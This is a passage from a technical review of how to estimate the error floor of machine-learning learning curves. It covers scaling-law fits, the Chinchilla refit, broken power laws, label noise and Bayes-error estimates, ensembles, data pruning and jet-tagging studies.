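They therefore summarise a curve with two other numbers. One is the error at a chosen size N, usually the full data set. The other is data-reliance, which measures how much the error depends on the amount of data around N:

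data-reliance = 2β·B·N^(−β)

If β is close to 0.5, quadrupling the data lowers the error by about half the data-reliance, and cutting the data to a quarter raises the error by about the full data-reliance. When β is exactly 0.5, data-reliance equals the reducible error at N.

The next table gives their results for fine-tuning a 26-million-parameter network on CIFAR-100, with N = 400 images per class. MoCo is a self-supervised method that matches altered views of an image. The last column comes from a second fit that uses only the three largest sizes and fixes β at 0.5.

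| Starting weights | Error at N | Data-reliance | β | E | E if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.7% | 20.9 points | 0.35 | −2.2% | 9.2% |
| Supervised on Places365 | 20.5% | 12.5 | 0.24 | −5.6% | 9.1% |
| MoCo on ImageNet | 18.7% | 11.2 | 0.30 | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| Supervised on ImageNet | 18.3% | 4.3 | 0.67 | 15.1% | 13.3% |

Pretraining mainly lowered data-reliance. MoCo cut it by almost half, and supervised pretraining on ImageNet by four fifths. In the fitted curves, MoCo's advantage, measured by the data multiplier r, falls from about 4.9 with 25 images per class to 2.8 with 400.

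The advantage of pretraining might eventually vanish. Subtracting data-reliance from the error at N gives a rough estimate of the error with unlimited labels: 6.7% from random weights, 7.5% after MoCo and 14.0% after supervised pretraining on ImageNet. The fitted curves for MoCo and random weights cross at about 12,500 images per class, which is 31 times the largest size tested. Hoiem and colleagues trust their curves only up to 1,600 images per class. From a similar comparison with supervised pretraining, they concluded only that its advantage "may disappear with enough data".

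The values of E don't reliably show where the plateau lies. Two are negative, which is impossible for an error rate. In the table, supervised pretraining on ImageNet appears to raise the floor by 17 points, but with β fixed at 0.5 the difference is only 4. Hoiem and colleagues noticed that steep curves tend to have high floors, and suggested that such networks stay too close to their starting weights. But the trade-off in the worked example produces the same pattern from measurement noise alone, so the pattern is weak evidence for their explanation.

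One more data point can change the conclusion. On Places365, the researchers fitted curves for a smaller network with and without the results for 1,600 images per class. Without them, the fitted floor was 33.2% from scratch and 40.9% after supervised pretraining, which would mean that pretraining raised the floor by almost 8 points. With them, the floors were nearly equal, at 35.8% and 35.7%. But the fitted errors at 400 images per class moved by only about 0.1 points.

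Larger differences are easier to establish. On CIFAR-100, keeping the smaller network's supervised ImageNet features frozen gave an E of 24.4%, compared with 12.5% after fine-tuning. With β fixed at 0.5, the estimates were 27.3% and 11.4%, respectively. The two methods' estimates of each floor differ by up to 3 points, but the floor with frozen features is much higher under both, by about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second. Some changes lower the error with little effect on data-reliance. When the whole network was fine-tuned on Places365, for example, data augmentation lowered the error about as much as using 1.8 times as many training images would have.

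### Two estimates of Chinchilla's floor

Many more training runs do not guarantee a reliable floor. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. The training was self-supervised and used no human labels. With N for parameters and n for training tokens, they fitted what people now call the Chinchilla law, after a model they built using it:

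loss(N, n) = E₀ + A·N^(−α) + B·n^(−β)

E₀ is the loss that would remain if both the model and its data grew without limit. The asymptotic error E of a model with N parameters is higher, at E₀ + A·N^(−α).

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of points in a published figure and refitted the same formula. The new fit had a higher floor and a steeper data curve than the original.

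| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E₀ | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |

Within the range of the data, the two laws predict nearly the same loss. For a model with 5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, they predict 2.20 and 2.22. Their values of E₀ differ by 0.12, which is four standard errors and about eight times the difference in predicted loss. The predictions are closer than the E₀ values because the law with the larger E₀ has a smaller data term.

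The main cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting penalty over the data points instead of adding it up, which made it so small that the optimiser stopped too soon. The same fault made their confidence intervals so narrow that, according to Besiroglu and colleagues, they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding β to 0.28 in the published paper made the predictions even worse, because it increases the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

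The new estimate is better, but its standard error of 0.03 depends on the formula being right. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that error by refitting the same formula to thousands of random resamples of the data. This shows how much the constants vary under that formula, but not how much a different formula would change them.

### A bend can look like a plateau

A learning curve that becomes shallower may be approaching a floor, or it may be changing from one power law to another. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that allows for both. With a single break, it is

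error(n) = E + B·n^(−β)·(1 + (n/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f)

The break is at n = d. Well below it, the last factor is close to 1 and the exponent is β. Well above it, the exponent is β + c, so a negative c makes the curve shallower. A smaller f makes the break sharper.

Such a curve can pass through all three points of the worked example with no floor if its exponent changes sharply from 0.236 to 0.155 at 4,000 examples. It reaches 3.2% error at 1.6 million examples, where the true curve is at 5.2% and has almost stopped falling. The bend in the cardiac MRI curve could also be a break between two power laws.

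An exponential curve errs in the opposite direction. The curve a·exp(−b·n) + c also passes through the same three points, but it levels off at 6.6%, barely below the last measurement. Exponentials approach their floor quickly, so the fitted floor tends to be close to the last measured error. *SpiderNets* (2025), which trained image models to predict people's fear of spider pictures, used this form with 50 to 313 images and reported the resulting plateau. Its 15 repeats at each size make the averages more reliable, but they do not test whether the curve is exponential.

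In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) give an example that plots loss against compute. They generated ten points from a power law whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33, with no floor and 2% noise, then fitted a single power law plus a constant floor. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, every fit within 1% of the best one predicted a loss between 0.12 and 0.24, whereas the curve that generated the data gives about 0.045. All these fits predicted too high a loss because the formula could describe the bend only as a floor.

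Broken power laws often forecast better. Caballero and colleagues tested them against four simpler formulas on predicting how error changes with the number of pretraining examples. The broken law was the most accurate on 69% of image tasks, where the pretraining was supervised, and on 75% of language tasks. A power law plus a constant was the most accurate on 4% and 5%. But each break adds three constants, and the researchers point out that a curve with enough breaks can fit almost anything. They suggest choosing the number of breaks by holding out the results at the largest sizes and checking which version predicts them best.

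No formula can predict a sharp break that lies well beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers, averaging more than 1,000 runs at each training-set size. The curve became much steeper at around 415 examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included sizes of at least 720, and even in a simulation without noise they needed sizes up to 415. A fit to a flat stretch therefore cannot rule out a later drop, like the few Yan and colleagues found.

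### How far recent studies trust such fits

Mlodozeniec and Frei found similar ambiguity in real results. They took four published collections of language-model training runs, including those behind Chinchilla and Llama 3, and searched for fits at least as good as the one the standard method returned. At 300 times the largest compute tested, these fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of this spread came from poor optimisation, since the standard fits were between 2% and 180% worse than the best possible one on the measure they were optimised for, and the rest came from ambiguity in the data. Each point was a single training run, and the analysis did not allow for differences between runs.

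Most published fits do not show this range. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that existing methods mostly return a single best curve. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that only 28 described how they fitted their curves and only 17 released the scores or the trained models. Most of the papers that reported how many data points they fitted used fewer than 50.

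Tuning some models better than others can also bend the curve. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 4 to 268 million parameters, increasing the data along with the model. When they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 8% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28% at 134 million. Equal tuning effort would therefore leave the smallest models furthest from their best. This would raise the error at the left end of the curve, making the early fall look steeper and the fitted floor higher.

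Some studies have more encouraging results. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) fitted curves to smaller training runs and tested them on larger ones. Including a constant for irreducible error, E, consistently improved the predictions, and fitting more points narrowed the confidence intervals. This is a good reason to include E in the formula, but it is weaker evidence of E's true value, which matters most beyond the largest run.

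*How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025), a study of chest X-rays, reports that the slope of the learning curve at about 50 examples strongly predicts the later plateau. This could help a hospital decide which diseases are worth labelling more scans for. However, the result is a correlation across many pairs of models and diseases, which does not show how precisely the method locates any single plateau.

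### What a credible claim of a plateau needs

Li and colleagues found no consensus on how wide a range of sizes a fit should cover or how far beyond that range one can extrapolate, so the thresholds below are judgements based on the examples above.

A power law plus a constant has three adjustable constants and a law with one break has six, so testing one against the other takes at least seven training sizes. The minimum of four that Hoiem and colleagues recommend is for comparing error and data-reliance, not for locating a floor. The sizes should span a factor of 100 or more, including at least a factor of ten beyond the point where the curve seems to flatten. In the worked example, the true error falls by 0.3 points between 160,000 and 1.6 million examples, while the broken power law falls by 1.4. A test set of 5,000 could detect that difference, but no test set could separate the two curves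 at the original three sizes.

The test set must be large enough to detect the smallest improvement that would contradict the claim. Detecting a fall of 0.4 points from an error of 5%, at two standard errors, takes about 24,000 test examples per model if the models are tested on separate samples. Testing both on the same examples takes fewer, but the analysis should then compare their answers example by example.

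If repeated runs differ by a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the average of five runs has a standard error of 0.13, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.19. Five runs at each data size in the flat part of the curve is therefore a reasonable minimum for detecting a change of 0.4 points, and noisier tasks need more. Each run should also use a different random subset of the data. This is impossible with the full data set, so the spread between those runs reflects only the randomness of training and understates the uncertainty.

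The settings need tuning at every training-set size, and the largest sizes should stay out of the first fit so that they can be used to test its predictions. To check the plan beforehand, an experimenter could simulate curves with and without a floor, using the planned sizes and repeats, and count how often the fit correctly identifies whether there is a floor. Didyk, Yarish and colleagues (2023), in *Strategies and Impact of Learning Curve Estimation for CNN-Based Image Classification*, simulated curves with a flat start, a power-law stretch and a floor, adding random variation from both the data and the training.

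A study claiming that pretraining moved the plateau also has to compare two uncertain floors. It could fit the pretrained and from-scratch curves together, once with separate values of E and once with a shared value. If the shared value predicts the held-out sizes equally well, the data provide no evidence that pretraining changed the floor. This would probably be true of the Places365 curves of Hoiem and colleagues when the largest size is included, since their separately fitted floors then differ by only 0.1 points.

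## Whether the plateau matches the noise in the labels

A fitted curve gives only a rough height for the plateau, but researchers can measure the noise in the labels directly by asking many people to label the same example or by checking existing labels for mistakes. If noise accounts for nearly all the error at the largest training size, then more labels, a larger model or pretraining can reduce that error only slightly. The comparison works only if the noise estimate and the test error refer to the same kind of label, and in some well-known comparisons they do not.

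### Wrong labels in the test set

Suppose a task has two classes and a random share ρ of the test labels are wrong. A model with true error e disagrees with a label when exactly one of the two is wrong. Either the model is right and the label wrong, with probability (1 − e)·ρ, or the model is wrong and the label right, with probability e·(1 − ρ). Adding these gives

measured error = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)·e

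With ρ = 5%, a perfect model has a measured error of 5%, and a model with a true error of 2% has a measured error of 6.8%. If a curve levels off at 6.8%, most of that error comes from the test labels, though someone who saw the curve might look for a better network.

Substituting the learning curve E + B·n^(−β) for e gives a new floor of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)·E and a new coefficient of (1 − 2ρ)·B, while the exponent and the data multiplier stay the same. Random flips shrink a one-point gap between a pretrained plateau and a from-scratch one only to 0.9 points, but they make the gap harder to detect. Near a true error of 2%, detecting the same difference takes about four times as many test examples, because a measured error of 6.8% varies more from sample to sample.

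The formula assumes that the wrong labels are independent of the model's mistakes. Suppose that annotators called every husky a wolf, in both the training set and the test set, and that huskies make up 5% of the images. A network that learns this mistake can reach 0% test error while misnaming every husky, whereas a network that names every image correctly has a test error of 5%. Systematic labelling mistakes can therefore put the plateau below the share of wrong labels and give a less accurate model the lower test error.

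### Wrong labels in the training set

Random flips in the training labels, by contrast, need not raise E as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. If η(x) is the true probability that input x belongs to class 1, flipping a random share ρ of the labels changes the probability that x is labelled 1 to ρ + (1 − 2ρ)·η(x). When ρ is below one half, this is above one half exactly when η(x) is, so the best guess for every input stays the same.

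Flipped labels do slow learning. If a fraction ρ of labels is flipped, finding the more likely class takes about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels on inputs where the two classes are almost equally likely. That is 1.2 times as many with 5% flipped, 2.8 times with 20% and 25 times with 40%. If a network behaved the same way, the flips would raise B and leave β and E unchanged.

Real networks can do worse, because a large one can memorise wrong labels. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, removed suspicious images from the ImageNet training set. They split the set into ten parts, trained a strong model on nine and compared its predictions for the tenth with the labels. After repeating this for each part, they dropped every image where the two disagreed, which left about 90% of the set. A standard 50-layer network then reached the following accuracies.

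| Passes through the training set | All images | Cleaned set |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 76.0% | 76.4% |
| 270 | 76.9% | 77.8% |
| 900 | 75.9% | 77.4% |

The smaller, cleaner set always gave better accuracy, and it helped most in the longest runs, when a network has the most time to memorise wrong labels. However, the strong model had also learned from outside data, so its choice of images may have passed on some of that knowledge. Some of the images it removed may also have been correctly labelled but hard.

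Systematic mistakes in the training labels do change the best predictor. If huskies are consistently labelled as wolves, a network with enough labels learns to classify them as wolves, and more labels of the same kind only make it more confident. The error floor E rises by 5 points when measured against correct test labels, but does not rise if the test labels contain the same mistake.

### Fifty answers for each image

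The photographs in CIFAR-10 are only 32 pixels wide, so people are sometimes unsure what they show. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues had about 2,500 people sort the 10,000 test images into the ten classes. Each person labelled 200 images, and the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 answers, or about 51 per image. Most of the uncertainty was in about 30% of the images.

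An image's soft label for a class is the share of people who choose that class. If 40 out of 50 people call an image an animal, its soft label for "animal" is 0.8. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) uses soft labels to estimate the Bayes error of two-class tasks, which is the error rate of the best possible predictor. That predictor always picks the more likely class, so it is wrong as often as the less likely class occurs. The Bayes error is therefore the average of min(c, 1 − c) over all images, where c is an image's soft label. For the image above, min(c, 1 − c) is 0.2. The calculation needs only the soft labels, not the images or a trained model.

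They split the ten classes into two groups in four ways and compared the estimated Bayes error for each split with the errors of four networks. The best network, a vision transformer, had a lower error than the estimate every time. No predictor can beat the true Bayes error on average, so something was wrong with the comparison. Overfitting to a familiar test set could not fully explain this, because the transformer also beat the estimate on a newly collected set of test images.

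Ishida and colleagues trace the problem to how the two sets of labels were made. The makers of CIFAR-10 searched the internet for the name of each class, shrank the images they found, and then had people remove mislabelled ones. The people who labelled CIFAR-10H saw only the shrunken images, without the search terms. Their uncertainty therefore overestimates the noise in the original labels.

When the researchers scored the transformer against answers drawn at random from the crowd, its error was equal to the estimate or slightly higher, so it predicted the crowd's answers nearly as well as possible. This result does not show how much it could still improve on the original labels.

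The method gave a clearer result on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing for which Ishida and colleagues collected new labels from a crowd. When the classes were grouped into two, the estimated Bayes error was 3.48%, and an ordinary network had an error of 3.85% against the crowd's labels. Noise accounts for about 90% of the network's error, which leaves roughly 0.4 points that a better model or more data could remove.

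In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) studied two faults in these estimates. One is that the estimate is too low when each image has few answers. When people are evenly split on an image, for example, the smaller share among 50 answers averages about 0.44 instead of 0.50. For CIFAR-10 grouped into animals and other objects, they prove that this bias is at most 0.28 percentage points. The transformer's error on the original labels was only 0.05%, or five images in 10,000, so this bound is too loose to show whether the transformer had reached the lowest possible error.

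The mismatch in labelling makes the estimate too high. To correct it, Ushio and colleagues use the crowd's answers only to rank the images from least to most likely to show an animal. They then fit a non-decreasing curve to the original labels along this ranking, a procedure called isotonic calibration. Suppose 80% of people call each image in some group an animal, but 999 in 1,000 of those images have "animal" as their original label. The corrected soft label is 0.999, so each image contributes 0.001 to the estimate instead of 0.2. If the crowd has ranked the images correctly, the estimate approaches the Bayes error for the original labels as the number of images grows.

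The correction removed the large overestimate on CIFAR-10. To check its accuracy, the researchers replaced a known share of the labels with random ones, which raises the Bayes error by a predictable amount. Replacing 10% of the labels flips only 5%, because half of the random labels are right by chance. Over many noise levels, the corrected estimates for CIFAR-10 missed the range of possible values by an average of 0.3 points. The estimates are precise enough to compare with a plateau of several per cent, but much too coarse for an error of 0.05%.

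With the entropy identity, CIFAR-10H can also show how much of a cross-entropy score is avoidable. Peterson and colleagues fine-tuned one network on the original labels and another of the same design on the crowd's answers for the same images. On held-out images, their cross-entropies against the crowd's answers were 0.42 and 0.27. The entropy of the answers cannot exceed the lower score, so at least 0.15 of the first network's score was avoidable. Against the original labels, the two networks scored almost the same, 0.12 and 0.13.

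Ishida and colleagues also estimated the Bayes error for predicting whether ICLR, a machine learning conference, would accept a paper. Their estimates were 6.8% for 2017 and 9.6% for 2022. These use only the reviewers' average scores, so someone who also read the reviews might predict the decisions better.

### Audits of existing test labels

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited the labels of ten well-known data sets directly, using trained models to flag doubtful ones. Five people then reviewed each flagged example, or each example in a sample of them for the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five accepted it. At least 0.15% of labels were wrong in MNIST, 0.54% in CIFAR-10, 5.8% in ImageNet and 10.1% in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. The average across all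 ten sets was 3.3%.

In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 15 of the 10,000 test labels were wrong. Ishida and colleagues cite a 2013 network with a test error of 0.21%, or 21 images. Up to 15 of those errors could be mistakes in the labels, so label noise may account for most of the network's error.

The share of wrong labels in ImageNet depends heavily on what counts as wrong. All three audits in the table examined the validation set, which researchers usually use as the test set.

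| Audit | What counted as wrong | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, crowd workers | A flagged label that fewer than three of five people accepted | 5.8% |
| Beyer and colleagues | A label that was not among those the raters accepted | 10.0% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, experts | Any problem, including in images that no model had flagged | about 20% |

The best single model that Beyer and colleagues tested had an error of 11.6% on the original labels. Label noise would explain half of that error by the first count and most of it by the second, while the third count is larger than the whole error. The experts spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 seconds for the crowd workers, and found problems with 16% of the unflagged labels. But in about half of all the cases they counted as errors, the image showed two things and the label named only one.

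ImageNet's makers had asked people whether an image showed one proposed class. Beyer and colleagues instead offered raters up to eight classes at a time, suggested by image models, and let them accept more than one. Under these new labels, known as ReaL, a model's first guess is correct if it matches any of the accepted classes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) took a similar approach with 10,000 of the images.

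By this standard, the original labels are right for 90.0% of images, the best single model for 90.6% and a combination of three models for 91.2%. A model can do better than the labels it learned from because random mistakes in the training labels tend to cancel out. The remaining 9% or so is only a rough measure of model error. Other raters judged some of those "mistakes" to be correct and others impossible to decide. The researchers also dropped 3,163 images for which the raters had accepted no label, and these may have been among the noisiest.

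Some progress on the original labels came from learning the annotators' habits. A photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor and a keyboard, which are separate ImageNet classes. A model that picked one of the correct classes at random would match the original label "desktop computer" 30% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71% of the time. By 2022 a Google model called CoCa had cut the error on the original labels to 9.0%, which is lower than the share of those labels that ReaL rejects, so CoCa must have reproduced some of the rejected labels.

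Small gains from pretraining can depend on which labels are used for scoring. A model pretrained with SimCLR scored 0.5 points above a supervised 50-layer network on the original labels but 0.1 points below it on ReaL. Among the more accurate half of the models, an extra point on the original labels corresponded to only about half a point on ReaL. He, Chen and colleagues measured the gains from masked autoencoders on the original labels, so part of those gains may come from predicting the annotators' choices better.

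Northcutt and colleagues found a larger reversal on 1,428 ImageNet images that had a wrong label and a clear replacement. NASNet-Large ranked first of 34 networks by the original labels of those images but 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger networks learn systematic mistakes in the labels more fully. The selection of images probably exaggerated the effect, because the researchers had used a ResNet-50 to flag labels and suggest replacements, and the 1,428 images were ones where people preferred its suggestion to the original label. This favours ResNet-50 and similar networks. On the whole test set, correcting the labels left the ranking largely unchanged.

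### Disagreement between annotators of medical images

Ishida and colleagues write that medical images tend to have a higher Bayes error, since even specialists can disagree about the right label. Disagreement is good evidence of noise, but counted pixel by pixel, the disagreement rate between pairs of experts can be up to twice the Bayes error. Suppose a share q of experts, less than half, would place a certain pixel outside the heart muscle. Two experts chosen at random disagree about it with probability 2q(1 − q), while the best predictor disagrees with a random expert with probability q, which is the Bayes error for that pixel. For q = 0.2, these probabilities are 32% and 20%.

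The floor also depends on whose labels the test uses. If one expert outlined all the scans, the noise may be only that person's inconsistency, as the animal-heart study suggested. If the test uses the average of many experts' outlines, individual slips largely cancel and the noise is lower still. Disagreement between experts can also be smaller than their actual error. If they all follow a rule that leaves out the same strip of muscle, they can agree perfectly and still get the muscle's volume wrong.

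Dice scores also depend on the size of the structure. If two outlines of a circular region differ by one pixel all the way round, their Dice score is 0.905 when the smaller outline has a radius of 10 pixels and 0.951 when it has a radius of 20. A lower score for a small structure therefore does not mean that experts outlined it less carefully.

Several experts would each need to outline the same test slices more than once to show how much of the plateau in the cardiac MRI study comes from noise in the labels. Researchers could then calculate the limit that noise sets, which is how well the best single outline of each slice matches the kind of outline used in the test. Agreement scores from other scans and other experts give only a rough idea of that limit.

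### Why repeated answers cannot measure the entropy of text

Repeated labels work for text when a task has only a few possible answers. Ushio and colleagues used a collection in which each item had 100 judgements of how sentences relate to one another. A language model instead predicts the next token the author wrote. A long passage usually occurs only once, so there is no second label to compare with the first.

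Researchers could ask other people to continue the passage, but those people would not have the author's knowledge or intentions, so their answers would measure a different kind of uncertainty, much as the CIFAR-10H answers did for images labelled with the help of a search term. Isotonic calibration does not solve this, because it handles only two classes and a language model predicts one of tens of thousands of tokens.

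Even 50 answers from the right distribution would be too few to estimate the entropy. If 1,000 continuations were equally likely, the entropy would be 10.0 bits, but the observed frequencies of 50 answers have an entropy of at most 5.6 bits, reached when all 50 differ. By the entropy identity, a language model's loss gives only an upper limit on the text's entropy. The two estimates of Chinchilla's floor, 1.69 and 1.82, therefore come only from fitted curves, and there is no direct measurement of the text's entropy to decide between them.

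## Which changes to the model or the data have moved a plateau

Researchers can learn about a plateau by trying to lower it, even when they can't measure the noise directly, as with text. Suppose a new training recipe lowers E from 0.05 to 0.03 with the same inputs, definition of a right answer and test population. The Bayes error depends only on those three things, so it has not changed. E can't be lower than the Bayes error, so the Bayes error is at most 0.03, and at least 0.02 of the old plateau was avoidable.

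This argument fails if the change adds inputs, because the Bayes error can then fall too. In the blurred-digit example, seeing the rest of the postcode lowered the Bayes error from 5% to 2.5%. A model whose error fell from 5% to 2.5% would have matched the Bayes error both before and after the change.

The argument also depends on a fall in E, not just a lower error at the largest training size. Many useful changes have only been shown to lower the error at that size. Hestness and colleagues found that changing the architecture shifted the curve down but left its exponent nearly the same. In experiments by Hoiem and colleagues, data augmentation acted much like a larger training set. Beyer and colleagues tested cleaned labels at only one data size. Self-pretraining is more likely to have lowered E, because it also helped networks fit their training examples.

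### Regularisation and ensembles on a fixed amount of text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low a language model's loss can go when text is limited but computation is not. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. The training was self-supervised, so n counts tokens, not human labels. The standard recipe is to repeat the text and enlarge the model, but both eventually caused overfitting. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss with the standard recipe was 3.75.

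Their first change was stronger weight decay. The largest models needed a setting of 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. With this and other settings tuned for each model size, the loss fell steadily as the model grew, following

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. An infinitely large model would therefore reach 3.43.

The second change was to train several models from different random seeds and average their outputs. With models of 300 million parameters each, the loss approached 3.34 as the number of models grew. Three of these models, with 900 million parameters in total, had a lower loss than the 3.43 estimated for a single model of unlimited size. An ensemble did better when its members were trained with more passes through the text and less weight decay than was best for a single model.

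| Recipe for 200 million tokens | What grows without limit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (best run) | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay | Size of one model | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | Number of models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for ensembles | Number of models | 3.27 |
| Ensemble of ever larger models | Number and size | 3.17 |

All of these losses except the first are extrapolations, though repeating the weight-decay fit with three seeds changed its limit by at most 0.02. The improvement does not depend on extrapolating to infinite size. The standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text, according to its fitted curve, to match an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models that was actually trained.

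So noise in the text did not cause the plateau at 3.75, and a further experiment showed that a shortage of parameters was not the whole cause either. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. This model reached 3.36, while the best model of the same size trained on the original text alone, with strong weight decay, reached 3.57. A network of that size could therefore represent a much better solution than ordinary training had found.

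### The same gains on the data axis

These limits are all for a fixed 200 million tokens, and more text would lower them all. In the learning-curve formula, each limit is an estimate of E + B·n^(−β) at one value of n, with a model or ensemble large enough that size no longer matters.

To estimate E, Kim and colleagues repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. They fitted a separate curve to the standard recipe, the recipe with strong weight decay, and the ensembles of ever larger models. The exponents β were between 0.23 and 0.24, and the values of E were between 1.89 and 1.96. If β and E are the same for all three, the recipes differ only in B, and each improvement is worth a constant multiple of the data. They put this multiple at 2.29 for strong weight decay and 5.17 for the ensembles.

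With E = 1.93 and β = 0.235, the standard recipe's reducible loss at 200 million tokens is 1.82. Using 5.17 times as much text would reduce it to 1.24, for a total loss of 3.17, which is 0.58 lower. The change to the recipe lowered the plateau in model size by the same amount, so it seems to have shifted the learning curve without moving its floor.

But the evidence for a shared floor is weak. Each curve fits three constants to only four points, which span a factor of eight in data, and the points for the ensembles come from two extrapolations. By the constants above, the best recipe would still have a loss of about 2.7 at 1.6 billion tokens, far above the supposed floor. Kim and colleagues call these fits noisy and note that the floors would be equal if every recipe reached the Bayes error with unlimited text and computation, but their experiments do not show that any would.

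Ensembles also helped when an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, was pretrained further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. Some of this gain came from a smaller batch size and repeated passes over the data, which alone raised a single model's score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%. The model trained on 73 billion tokens used the original settings.

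### Choosing which examples to keep

Researchers who study learning curves usually assume that the training examples are a random sample. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked whether selecting them deliberately instead could make error fall faster than a power law. Their theory concerns the perceptron, a classifier that separates two classes with a single flat boundary. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and a "student" perceptron learns from the labelled examples. The labels contain no noise, so the Bayes error is zero.

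With n random examples, the student's error falls as 1/n. Most new examples lie far from the boundary, where the student already classifies them correctly, so each one adds less information than the last. Data pruning ranks the examples by their distance from an estimated boundary and keeps only the closest, which are the hardest.

If the kept fraction is fixed, the error first falls exponentially with the number of kept examples, but later falls only as 1/n. Pruning at a fixed rate therefore lowers B and leaves the final exponent at 1. Continuing the exponential fall requires discarding a larger share as the pool grows, which works only if the ranking is accurate. For a very large pool, keeping less than 24% brings no further benefit when the estimated boundary is 10 degrees off, and the limit rises to 46% at 20 degrees. A better ranking delays the return to a power law, but this theory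 has no plateau because the error approaches zero with or without pruning.

When image networks were trained from scratch on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), error also fell faster than a power law as the number of kept images grew. For SVHN, Sorscher and colleagues subtracted the same floor of 1.1% from every curve to make the slopes easier to see. That plot is therefore evidence about the slopes, but it only assumes that the curves share a floor.

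The horizontal axis in these experiments shows the number of images kept for training, not the number labelled. Most of the ranking methods need a label for every image in the pool, so they save computation but not labels. Sorscher and colleagues also built a ranking that needs no labels. It uses self-supervised features to group similar images and treats those far from the centre of their group as hard. With it they could discard about 20% of ImageNet with little loss of accuracy. Using this ranking to decide which images to label would be equivalent to a data multiplier of about 1.25.

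Pruning the training data can also raise the plateau. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (Ayed and Hayou, 2023) analyses methods that score each example and keep a fixed share with the best scores. The kept examples have a different distribution from the full data, and with enough of them the model converges to the best predictor for that altered distribution. If this is not also the best predictor for the original data, some extra error remains however large the pool gets, which does not happen with random pruning.

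Wrong labels can cause this. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong and the score ranks all of those examples among the hardest. If we keep the hardest 20%, a quarter of the kept labels are wrong, and if we keep the hardest 8%, most are. This problem doesn't arise in the perceptron theory because the teacher's boundary is right for every example, so it remains the best answer for any subset.

Ayed and Hayou argue that score-based pruning is generally unsuitable when it keeps 30% of the data or less. Earlier experiments had found that most such methods did worse than random choice in that range. They suggest choosing some of the kept examples, such as a tenth, at random to correct the distribution. This worked in simple simulations and looked promising on images, but they do not claim that it reliably beats random pruning.

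### Richer inputs for jet classifiers

The clearest differences in fitted floors come from particle physics, where simulators can produce many labelled examples. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from scratch to identify which kind of particle had produced a jet. They used JetClass, a set of 100 million simulated jets in ten classes, and varied how much information about each jet the network received. The simplest input gave only the momentum and direction of each particle. The full input had 21 features, including the particle's type and how far its track passed from the collision point.

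The last column gives the loss at 100 million jets according to the fitted curves.

| Inputs | E (68% interval) | β | Loss at 100 million jets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum and direction, 40 particles | 0.74 (0.67–0.77) | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| 21 features, 10 particles | 0.59 (0.57–0.61) | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 21 features, 40 particles | 0.33 (0.30–0.34) | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| 21 features, 128 particles | 0.32 (0.29–0.34) | 0.22 | 0.42 |

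The exponent hardly changed, but the floor fell by more than half. The differences in the floor are much larger than the uncertainty of the fits, except between 40 and 128 particles, where the intervals overlap. An average jet has only about 40 particles, so the longer list seldom adds much. By these fits, a network with the full inputs needs roughly 150,000 jets to reach a loss of 0.74. A network with only momentum and direction would approach that loss only as the number of jets grew without limit.

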